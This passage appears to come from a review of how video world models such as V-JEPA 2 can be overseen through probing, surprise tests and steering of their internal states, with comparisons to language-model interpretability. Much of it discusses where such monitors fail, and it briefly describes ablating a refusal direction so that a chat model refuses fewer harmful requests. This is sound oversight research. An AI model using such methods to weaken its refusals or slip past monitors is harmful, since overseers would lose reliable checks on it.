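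These studies compare models that predict embeddings with models that predict pixels, and none of them probes a language model's internal states. They can test one worry about JEPAs, that an encoder free to drop detail leaves an overseer less to read than one that must reproduce every pixel. But the comparison can't show whether a JEPA is easier or harder to oversee than a language model, because a masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels, also computes in unlabeled vectors and needs the same probes.

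### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, and checking whether they look longer at the impossible one. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In a typical pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in only one.

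V-JEPA encodes some frames and predicts the embeddings of the frames that follow. The researchers then measure how far the prediction is from the embeddings of what actually happened:

surprise = ‖predicted embeddings − actual embeddings‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. They average this over the video, and V-JEPA passes if the impossible video has the higher average. The test needs no labels and no trained probe. VideoMAEv2 can take it too, with pixels in place of embeddings.

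V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66 percent on GRASP, also simulated, and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Guessing would score 50 percent, but some clips contain accidental clues, so the researchers also ran 20 untrained networks as a baseline. Only V-JEPA scored significantly better than these networks on all three sets. VideoMAEv2 scored barely above them.

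The results varied by property. On IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA scored 85.7 percent for object permanence (objects continue to exist when hidden), compared with 51.4 percent for untrained networks. On GRASP, it showed no significant gain for collisions, solidity or constant colour. For each model and property, the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best score. Fixing that number lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

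The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 may come partly from their training data, which Garrido and colleagues acknowledge was different. The researchers' other experiments show how much data can matter. V-JEPA scored close to chance after training only on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, but over 70 percent on every IntPhys property after training on 128 hours of unique footage from tutorial videos. The choice of which patches to hide mattered less, since hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about 5 points. Prediction error also measures only the accuracy of the predictor's output, so VideoMAEv2's encoder might store information about physics that its pixel errors do not reveal.

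An overseer would see a single video, without a matched one to compare it with. To test this harder case, the researchers took the highest surprise in each video and calculated how often a possible video scored higher than an impossible one. On IntPhys's private test set, this error rate for the largest V-JEPA was 8.0 percent when an object vanished in plain view and 28.1 percent when it vanished behind a screen. When an object jumped from one place to another behind a screen, the rate was 43.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did much worse in the first case, at 18 percent, and slightly worse in the other two, at 30 and 47 percent. Surprise could therefore serve as a simple monitor for visible anomalies, but it is much less reliable for hidden ones.

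Garrido and colleagues also tested two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by asking which of two videos broke the laws of physics. Both did only marginally better than untrained networks, and Qwen2-VL often gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison is also uneven, because the language models had to answer a question in words while V-JEPA only had to produce a prediction error.

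### Camera motion, anomalies and physics by layer

In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues trained lightweight probes on the layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. They report ROC AUC, which is how often, in percent, a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is chance.

The embedding-predicting and pixel-predicting models showed the same overall pattern on three properties. Both scored above 90 on camera motion and above 60 on anomaly detection, and both stayed near chance on intuitive physics. Their camera-motion scores peaked 60 to 70 percent of the way through the network, which fits the similar transition with depth that *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports for both.

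The physics result may differ from V-JEPA's 98 percent on IntPhys because the two studies measured different things. Musa and colleagues probed the encoder, which processes the whole clip. If a ball vanishes, the encoder only has to represent a ball that vanishes; it doesn't have to mark the event as impossible. The surprise test also uses the predictor, whose prediction can turn out to be wrong. If this explanation is right, an overseer who probed only the encoder would miss a signal that the full model provides. Differences between the models and test clips may also have contributed.

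### Degraded and reversed video

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) compared four encoders of about 300 million parameters each: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. VideoPrism is a Google model that learns partly by matching videos to captions. The researchers froze the encoders and trained the same type of attentive probe on each to name the action in a clip. They then degraded the test clips with noise, blur and other corruptions, or hid parts of them.

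The researchers ran the tests on Something-Something v2, which has 174 kinds of action, and repeated most of the tests on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. The table gives the kitchen results, which include V-JEPA 1 to check the effect of training data size. "Retained" is accuracy on the altered clips as a share of accuracy on clean ones. The last column is the cosine similarity between a clip's embeddings and those of the same clip played backwards. A lower value means the embeddings depend more on the direction of time.

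| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Retained under corruption | Retained when partly hidden | Similarity to reversed clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 0.48 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.37 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 0.37 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 81.0% | 75.9% | 0.57 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 0.85 |

All three JEPAs were more accurate than VideoMAEv2 on clean video and kept somewhat more of their accuracy on corrupted video. When the researchers removed patches at the highest setting, V-JEPA 2.1 classified 61.1 percent of the kitchen actions correctly, while VideoMAEv2's accuracy fell to 8.8 percent.

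V-JEPA 1's results cast doubt on Alrasheed and colleagues' view that the results on hidden input are direct evidence for predicting embeddings. V-JEPA 1 has the same objective and size as V-JEPA 2 but was trained on about 2 million clips instead of 22 million, for fewer steps, and on shorter clips at a lower resolution. It retained only 1.5 points more than VideoMAEv2 when clips were partly hidden. Most of the advantage appeared in the later models, so data, training length or resolution explains it at least as well as the objective does.

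Sensitivity to the direction of time is more likely to be an effect of the objective. V-JEPA 1 and V-JEPA 2 had almost the same similarity score despite the elevenfold difference in data, and both scored well below VideoMAEv2. The researchers also tested a linear probe on 17 pairs of opposite actions with the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, where guessing scores 50 percent. V-JEPA 1 reached 67.8 percent, V-JEPA 2 66.0, V-JEPA 2.1 63.1, VideoPrism 60.7 and VideoMAEv2 56.8.

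It is less clear how V-JEPA learns the direction of time. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that it does so by predicting hidden future patches from earlier ones. But Garrido and colleagues explain that V-JEPA's masks cover a region for the whole length of the clip, so training never requires it to predict the future from the past alone. When they also hid the end of each clip, V-JEPA did slightly worse on IntPhys.

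An early version of the test with opposite actions paired the same action with different objects, such as taking a plate and taking a cup. The result favoured VideoMAEv2, which separated these pairs better than it separated actions with different verbs. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 separated these pairs worse than they separated actions with different verbs. The type of model that is easier to read may therefore depend on whether the overseer wants to know what an object is or which way it is moving.

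However, the embedding-predicting models sometimes do better on fine detail. Something-Something v2 includes 22 kinds of pretended or failed action, such as pretending to pick something up, where the only visible clue may be that the fingers never touch the object. The probes identified nearly all of these more accurately from the V-JEPA models' features than from VideoMAEv2's, and the gap was largest where contact was the main clue. But a smaller VideoMAE, fine-tuned on labelled clips, was about as accurate on these actions as a probe on frozen V-JEPA 2. A model pretrained to predict pixels can therefore learn the distinction from labels, even if it is harder to probe from the frozen features.

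A monitor that raised an alarm only when embeddings moved far from their usual values would have missed VideoPrism's failure on Something-Something clips with patches removed. With the most patches removed, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with those of the intact clips, but its accuracy fell to 2.7 percent. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings shifted more, and its accuracy was 46.1 percent.

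Finally, the researchers attached the same small predictor and planner to each frozen encoder and used each combination to control a simulated robot arm. With degraded video, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, VideoPrism in 12 and VideoMAEv2 in one. This suggests that the differences between encoders matter in practice. However, the set-up may suit JEPAs, whose training already favours embeddings that a predictor can forecast.

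Some of the gaps may also come from the set-up. The researchers could check only their V-JEPA 1 score against a published one. They measured 70.3 percent on Something-Something v2, and the published score was 69.5. They had no such check for VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism, which scored 51.8 and 29.9 percent. The V-JEPA models had also seen clips from this dataset in training, without labels. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with an effect of the training objective, because isolating that effect would require retraining every model on the same data.

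### Reading a robot's actions

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models, cites a probing study as showing that prediction, not reconstruction, makes a video model's internal states informative about actions. That study, *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026), draws more cautious conclusions.

Yeom and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small neural network received an encoder's features and had to recover the robot's action, which consists of seven numbers for the movement, rotation and gripper. They trained this probe on ten tasks and tested it on four others. They also fine-tuned the encoders to recover actions from consecutive frames, then discarded the part that had produced the answers and trained a new probe. The scores are R², and a negative value is worse than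 always guessing the average action:

| Encoder | Original training | Frozen | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings, from video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Embeddings, from video | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| VideoMAE | Pixels, from video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Embeddings, from still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| SDXL VAE | Pixels, from still images | −0.55 | −0.41 |

Before fine-tuning, VideoMAE, the model trained on pixels, scored slightly higher than either JEPA. Models trained on video scored much higher than models trained on still images. Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the low score of SDXL VAE, which compresses and reconstructs single images, because VideoMAE also reconstructs pixels and scored well.

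V-JEPA 2 moved ahead of VideoMAE after fine-tuning, but a second comparison with matched training budgets reduced its lead to 0.863 against 0.829. In that comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned copies on shuffled actions, so that each pair of frames came with the wrong action. These copies scored lower than the frozen models, which shows that the improvement came from the correct actions and not from extra training alone. The two models are the same size, but their training videos differed, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap reflects the objective.

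Two further results limit what an overseer could do with such probes. When the researchers added strong noise to the images, the score of a probe trained on clean images fell from 0.40 to −1.18 for frozen V-JEPA 2 and from 0.46 to −2.54 for frozen VideoMAE. After fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.66 under the same noise and VideoMAE scored 0.11. On all 26 held-out tasks instead of four, frozen V-JEPA 2 scored −0.006 and frozen VideoMAE scored −0.186, so a probe can look useful on a few tasks and fail on slightly different ones.

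The choice of layer also matters. In frozen V-JEPA 2, the score peaked at 0.516 in the fifteenth block and dropped to 0.394 by the twenty-second. Probing only the final output would underestimate what the model had computed in earlier blocks.

Other evidence also suggests that the structure of a scene can be recovered from models trained on pixels. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* applied shallow readouts to a range of video models and found that the best video generators encoded a lot of information about 3D objects and scenes, despite having no 3D training data.

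### Applying the loss to visible patches

V-JEPA 2.1 provides a more controlled test of the objective, because Mur-Labadia and colleagues changed the loss step by step while keeping the training data the same. Because V-JEPA 2's loss covers only the missing patches, the vector for a visible patch does not have to describe that patch, and the encoder can use it to collect information about the whole scene. In a video of a kitchen, the vector at the position of a knife might mostly describe the kitchen. The researchers suspected that this was why linear probes found so little local detail, and tested it by applying the loss to visible patches too:

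| Loss applied to | Overlap with correct object regions | Error in estimated depth | Accuracy in naming actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches only | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8% |
| Missing and visible patches | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5% |
| Missing and visible patches, at several layers | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1% |

The new loss made objects and distances easier to read, but it lowered accuracy in naming actions by 10 points. Applying the loss at several layers of the encoder recovered nearly all of those points.

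The results also depended on how the loss on visible patches was weighted. The predictor receives these patches' embeddings as input, so it could lower the loss by copying them. With full weight on every visible patch, object overlap was only 24.6 and action accuracy fell to 51.1 percent. The version in the table gives more weight to visible patches near the missing ones and phases in the new loss gradually.

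In this case the objective clearly caused the change, even though both versions predict embeddings. For local detail, which parts of the input the loss covers may matter more than whether the model predicts embeddings or pixels.

### What a successful probe shows

Suppose an encoder stores the position p of a ball and the position q of a box, and an overseer wants to know whether the two objects are touching. In suitable units, they touch when |p − q| is less than 1. The ball is to the left of the box as often as to the right.

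A linear probe can compute p − q, but contact corresponds to the middle of its range, and no weighted sum of p and q is high in the middle and low at both ends. The linear probe therefore fails even though the embedding contains the information needed to detect contact. A small neural network can learn the rule and succeed. Its success shows that the embedding contains both positions, but not that the video model represents contact, because the network may have computed contact itself.

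The same uncertainty applies to the studies above. Alrasheed and colleagues' attentive probe has 15.9 million parameters, about 5 percent as many as the encoder, and learned from labelled clips. Using the same probe design for every encoder makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how much of each result comes from the probe rather than the encoder. Simple probes can also miss information because researchers often average the embeddings over all patches first, which can erase where things are. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* adds attentive probes for this reason.

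*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets. A score near 100 percent means that the probe did no better than the control. This comparison can expose a probe that only appears to work, but it can't show whether the model represents a property or the probe computes it from other information in the embeddings.

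A property can also be easy to decode from a model that performs poorly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several versions of a JEPA world model on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the four versions that did not collapse, linear probes recovered the state of the scene with R² between 0.89 and 0.90, and the scores of probes for the agent's actions differed by at most 0.03. Yet success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent, so an overseer could not have told the worst planner from the best from the probe scores alone.

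*LeWorldModel* (2026) found a similar mismatch when comparing its new world model with another, PLDM, in a simulated environment called TwoRoom. The new model matched or beat PLDM on every probe of physical quantities but was worse at planning. The paper attributes the weaker planning to either the part of the model that predicts the next state or the planning procedure, and probing the encoder doesn't examine either one.

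## Intervention studies on video models

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it detects, so researchers also intervene by deleting or steering part of an internal state and measuring what changes. They can learn what the model does with the information by measuring its own output, whereas measuring a second probe's reading shows mainly that the two probes agree.

Sonia Joseph and colleagues ran a broad set of intervention tests in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, released in February 2026. They studied three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and used VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, for comparison.

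### Where physics and motion become readable

Joseph and colleagues first trained a linear probe at every layer to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. The videos come in pairs that differ only at a single moment, when an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses course. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50 percent in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent about one third of the way through the network. The researchers call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

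The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, though its smaller versions did not show it reliably. Embedding prediction is therefore not necessary for the rise. The result also qualifies the finding by Musa and colleagues that encoder probes stay near chance on intuitive physics. At least for IntPhys scenes, information that an event was impossible can be decoded from an encoder.

To find out which physical quantities appear at this depth, the researchers rendered 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. A second set of 280 clips showed an accelerating ball. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the first layers, but direction reliably only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the encoder does not seem to compute velocity first and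 derive acceleration from it.

Early layers contain only fragments of information about direction, each tied to a particular place in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, single patches begin to contain enough information to identify the direction. From about this depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half. A monitor attached to an earlier layer could work for balls on the left but fail for balls on the right.

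### Separate subspaces and shared attention

The encoder appears to use mostly different dimensions for direction and physical plausibility, although both become readable at the same depth. Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces that the two sets of probes use. In the first twenty layers, the average angle between the subspaces was never smaller than 69°, where 0° would mean that one lies inside the other and 90° would mean that they share nothing.

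The angle between the two subspaces dropped to about 51.5° in the last four layers, but by then the direction subspace had grown to 400 of the 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would cover 39 percent (400/1,024) of any other subspace, which matches the measured overlap. At every depth, the two subspaces overlapped about as much as chance predicts.

The researchers conclude that the encoder does not reuse direction when it represents whether an event is possible. The angles don't fully support this conclusion, since they show only that the encoder represents direction and possibility in different dimensions. An encoder could use direction to work out that a ball has reversed course, then store whether the event is possible in other dimensions. An overseer therefore can't rely on a probe for direction to also detect impossible events.

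The two abilities do depend on some of the same parts of the model. In a transformer, attention lets each patch collect information from other patches, and attention heads that focus on patches nearby in space and time appear in the Physics Emergence Zone. The researchers blocked this local attention only in that zone. They zeroed the attention to all patches within a certain distance, or within a certain number of two-frame time steps, and rescaled the rest.

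| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 13 patches and 6 time steps away | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Removing nearby patches or nearby moments barely affected how well direction could be read from the encoder, but removing both nearly destroyed it. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, so the cut did not simply damage the whole encoder, although the largest cut did cause general damage. Without attention to the nearest three time steps, the encoder could no longer separate possible from impossible videos, but direction remained largely readable.

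### A ring-shaped code for direction

Directions wrap around, as joint angles do, so a single number is a poor way to store them. A ring avoids the problem by storing the angle θ as a pair:

(cos θ, sin θ)

A ball's direction of motion can be written as the cosine and sine of its angle, so right (0°) is (1, 0), up (90°) is (0, 1), and 60° is (0.50, 0.87). A linear probe for direction predicts both numbers because one isn't enough to determine the angle. For example, 60° and 300° both have a cosine of 0.50.

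Joseph and colleagues found such a ring among individual neurons of V-JEPA 2. They modelled each neuron's activity as

activity = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

A neuron with β₁ = β₂ = 1, for example, is most active for motion at 45°. At the Physics Emergence Zone, the neurons' preferred directions covered the full circle. The researchers found no such organisation for speed, or for direction in the first layer. Changing only the plane of the ring did not steer direction effectively, which suggested that the encoder also stores direction elsewhere.

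To measure how widely, they used iterative orthogonal probing:

1. Train a linear probe to predict cos θ and sin θ from the internal states X.
2. Find the directions Q that the probe's weights span.
3. Remove those directions from the states, X ← X − XQQᵀ.
4. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does little better than guessing.

Suppose an embedding has four coordinates. The first two hold the exact cosine and sine of a ball's direction of motion, and the other two hold noisier copies. For a ball moving at 60°, the embedding might be (0.50, 0.87, 0.55, 0.80). The first probe relies on the exact pair. Removing that pair leaves (0, 0, 0.55, 0.80), from which a second probe can still estimate an angle of about 55°. Removing the second pair leaves nothing from which a third probe could estimate the direction. The method therefore counts four dimensions, even though direction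 is a single variable.

In V-JEPA 2, direction took roughly 40 to 50 features at the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output, while the distinction between possible and impossible videos took about 20. These counts are rough. Another analysis in the paper found 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8, and the result depends on how low a score must fall before the procedure stops.

### Steering direction in V-JEPA 2

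To steer the model, the researchers chose a target angle and replaced the part of a layer-8 state that lies in the direction subspace, leaving the rest unchanged. They chose the new values so that all the probes would output the target angle. The decoded angle was within 0.5° of the target when they used every probe direction, but over 80° off when they used a single probe.

In a stricter test in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate evaluation probe on 103 others, then steered those 103 clips towards 90°. Before steering, the evaluation probe's reading was 82.9° from the target on average, because the clips contained all eight directions. Steering with 20 probes reduced this error to 11.9°, but with one to five probes it stayed above 50°.

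This is better evidence because the evaluation probe's weights did not come from the steering procedure. However, the probe reads the edited states at layer 8, so its score cannot show how they would affect the later layers or the predictor.

Suppose an embedding holds ten copies of the cosine-sine pair, each with its own small errors, and the evaluation probe averages all ten. A ball is moving right, and a researcher changes one copy from 0° to 90°. The average becomes (0.9, 0.1), which the probe decodes as about 6°, 84° short of the target. Changing five copies gives 45°, and only changing all ten gives 90°. By this measure, direction looks very hard to steer. But if the predictor uses only the first copy the researcher changed, that edit alone would completely redirect the prediction, and changing the other nine would have no effect.

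A direct test would pass the edited state through the rest of the encoder and the predictor. The researchers could then compare the predicted embeddings with those of a real clip in which the ball moves in the target direction. Because this compares embeddings directly, V-JEPA 2's predictions would not need to be converted into words or pixels.

A similar problem affects the main steering result for a pixel-predicting model. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe at layer 5 of a small VideoMAE to separate possible from impossible videos, which it did with 70.1 percent accuracy. Alam then added the probe's own weight vector to the model's internal states, and the estimated probability that a video was impossible went to 1 or 0, depending on the vector's sign.

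That probability came from the same layer-5 probe, so the result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The probe computes a score w·x + b from the state x. Adding α units of w/‖w‖ to the state raises the score by α‖w‖ for every video, and a large enough α changes any classification. Alam also found no effect from edits after layer 5, but such edits cannot change a reading taken at layer 5, wherever the model represents physics. This finding therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation sits in the earlier layers.

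Iterative probing found only two or three directions for plausibility in the VideoMAE model, compared with 20 in V-JEPA 2. Predicting pixels may not be the reason for this difference, because the VideoMAE model was also much smaller, and its probe started at 70 percent accuracy rather than 90, so it had less accuracy to lose before reaching chance.

### Deleting the direction subspace

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, examines the same 24-layer, 326-million-parameter V-JEPA 2 encoder using 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions. A probe classified the direction correctly for 96 percent of clips at layer 4 and for all of them by layer 7. Information about direction was spread over 57 percent of the encoder's dimensions. Both studies found that V-JEPA 2 does not keep this information in one or two places.

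The paper applies three families of interventions and compares them with four matched controls. Deleting the direction subspace at layer 7 had an effect 43 times as large as deleting random directions. The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 and 5.3 on real clips from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. A random direction usually carries little information about any particular property, so a high ratio shows that the subspace matters more than random directions, but not how much the model depends on it. The much lower ratio for real video suggests that results from synthetic clips may overstate how cleanly direction can be isolated.

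The subspaces matched only moderately, with an alignment score of 0.35, but the score for retained causal effect was 0.99. The paper concludes that the causal role of direction is far more stable than its geometry.

The signal at layer 4 seems to conflict with Joseph and colleagues' finding that direction becomes reliably readable only around layer 8. But the two studies used different clips, and their probes had different tasks. One probe had to choose among eight directions, while the other had to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, where small errors also count. Early layers also contain fragments of direction, so a probe that combines many patches could succeed several layers before one that reads a single patch. Running both probes on both sets of clips would show how much of the difference remains when the task and clips are the same.

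### Three editing methods on a small world model

A hobbyist experiment illustrates how training data can limit steering. orikabeli, in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, edited the 15-million-parameter LeWorldModel on PushT, the simulation in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block. Three methods were tried:

- Linear steering adds a direction fitted to a property, such as the arm's horizontal position.
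- Activation patching copies part of the internal state from another frame.
- Feature clamping uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal states into many features of which few are active at once, and fixes the value of selected features.

The first two methods could move the arm in the embedding without changing much else. No method could move the block alone, probably because the block only moves in the training data when the arm pushes it. Small networks trained to read positions from the embeddings measured the effects, so this test also did not measure changes in the model's predictions. Iterative probing found about 21 directions for the arm's position, yet a single vector could steer it, so a researcher does not always have to change every direction that carries a property.

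### The contrast with language models

Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with language models, where a single direction can control even complex behaviour. Their main example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that removing one direction from a chat model's internal states made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

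Later work corrected this account by finding more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested. Any positive mixture of a cone's basis directions strengthens refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests with missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53° to 66°.

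Even so, adding any of the directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

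This makes the contrast with V-JEPA 2 less striking. Steering refusal means pushing a model towards one of two outcomes, while steering motion means setting a circular variable to a particular value, which takes at least two dimensions even in the simplest code. The experiments also measured success differently:

| Property | Model | What the edit changed | What measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
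| Motion direction | V-JEPA 2 | 20 probes, each with two directions | A separate probe at the same layer |
| Impossible event | VideoMAE | One direction | The probe that supplied the direction |
| Refusal | Gemma, Llama and Qwen | One direction | A classifier that read the model's answer |
| Day of the week | Llama 3.1 | Position on a fitted ring | The model's next-token probabilities |

The abstract of the ICML version of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* describes the number of dimensions as "orders of magnitude more" than in language models, but the numbers above support a smaller gap. Forty dimensions are 40 times as many as one, and eight times as many as the five in the largest refusal cones.

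Days of the week are a closer match for motion direction, because they also form a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that several language models represent the days in a ring. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the ring to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such rings correspond closely to distances between the models' outputs, and recommends steering along the curve. It also applies this approach to the position of a simulated car in a video world model.

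Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the internal state of Llama 3.1 around the weekday ring in equal steps, starting at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states instead of a continuous scale.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between Wednesday and Thursday on the ring represent the time of day. Prompts with different clock times shifted the state along the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the state along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. A change of the same size outside the ring, along the difference between late and early hours, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. They could test this because the model completes the sentence with an hour. No one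 has run a comparable test on the ring in V-JEPA 2, so it is unclear whether the predictor uses it as a continuous scale.

Probes can also mislead in language models. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later layers. Steering improved by a median of 17 percent in Llama and 118 percent in Gemma, while Qwen and Mistral improved less than Gemma. Classification accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions that predict a concept but have little influence on the output. Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, is another way to look for directions that influence the model's output.

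### What a fair comparison would need

V-JEPA 2 and a chat model differ in training data, size, tasks and input type as well as in what they predict. To isolate the effect of the prediction objective, researchers would have to train models that differ only in that objective, edit the same property in each, and measure the result in the same way.

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, shows what the first part could look like, although it compares embeddings with pixels instead of tokens. Modgil trained a JEPA and a pixel predictor on the same simulations of swirling fluid, with the same encoder design and three training runs each, and fixed the criteria for success before opening the test data. An untrained encoder served as a control. Probes gave these R² scores:

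| Property | JEPA | Pixel predictor | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vortices | 0.752 | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Viscosity | 0.457 | 0.710 | 0.481 |

Training made the number of vortices easier to read from the JEPA and viscosity easier to read from the pixel predictor. Each model scored slightly below an untrained network on the other property. Without that comparison, the pixel predictor's score of 0.52 for vortices might have looked like evidence that it had learned to represent them. The number of vortices was also slightly easier to read from a JEPA trained on artificial, non-physical motion than from the one trained on real fluid dynamics. The gains therefore do not show that the JEPA had learned the physics of fluids.

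Modgil also tested steering, but only in models that turn their internal states back into an image of the flow. One probe direction predicted how the flow's energy was divided between large and small swirls, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the internal state along that direction barely changed the image.

A later experiment by Modgil suggests why. Modgil gave the decoder, which draws the image, a small control code in addition to its main input. As long as the main input carried a clean copy of the same information, changing the code had little effect on the size of the swirls. When noise degraded that copy during training, a usable control appeared in three of five new training runs, one short of the criterion Modgil had set, and in none of the control models. A decoder can evidently ignore one copy of a property when it has a better one, as in the ten-copy example above.

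An intervention study also has to measure its outcome in the model's behaviour. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot, along probe directions and measures the result in a simulator. As a control, it also steers the model along random directions of the same size. It found a direction that worked when its method accounted for how the part of the model that outputs actions responds to a change, which the probe's direction alone doesn't reflect.

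To compare token and embedding prediction, researchers could describe the same simulated scenes in text and video, then train a token predictor on the text and a JEPA of similar size on the video. They could edit each model's representation of a ball's direction and check whether the token predictor's description and the JEPA's predicted embedding match a scene in which the ball moves in the new direction. They would also have to check that the ball's speed, colour and position stay the same. Because the two models would differ in input as well as objective, researchers would also need to train a pair of models on the same text, one to predict tokens and one to predict embeddings, to isolate the effect of the objective.

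## Translating internal states into words, images or symbols

Probes and steering only cover properties that a researcher has already thought of. A readout that turns a state into words or a picture can also show things nobody asked about, which helps an overseer look for unexpected behaviour. But most readouts add a second trained network, which may fill in plausible detail that the state doesn't contain. Researchers have tested for this problem most thoroughly in language models.

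### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A language model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with its vocabulary table, W_U, to score the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same table to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training and returns a ranked list of words. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers use different coordinates, so the words often make little sense.

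Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, correct for the change of coordinates. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last-layer state at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 prompts. The Jacobian lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

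softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and the vocabulary vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". For a middle-layer state of (0.1, 0.9), the logit lens ranks "web" first. If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, J_ℓ turns the state into (0.9, 0.1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

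Derivatives computed on a single prompt also depend on how that prompt uses a concept. Averaging them over many prompts leaves a state's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. An older method, the tuned lens, fits a map for each layer so that the resulting words match the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens often gives the answer early and misses the intermediate steps.

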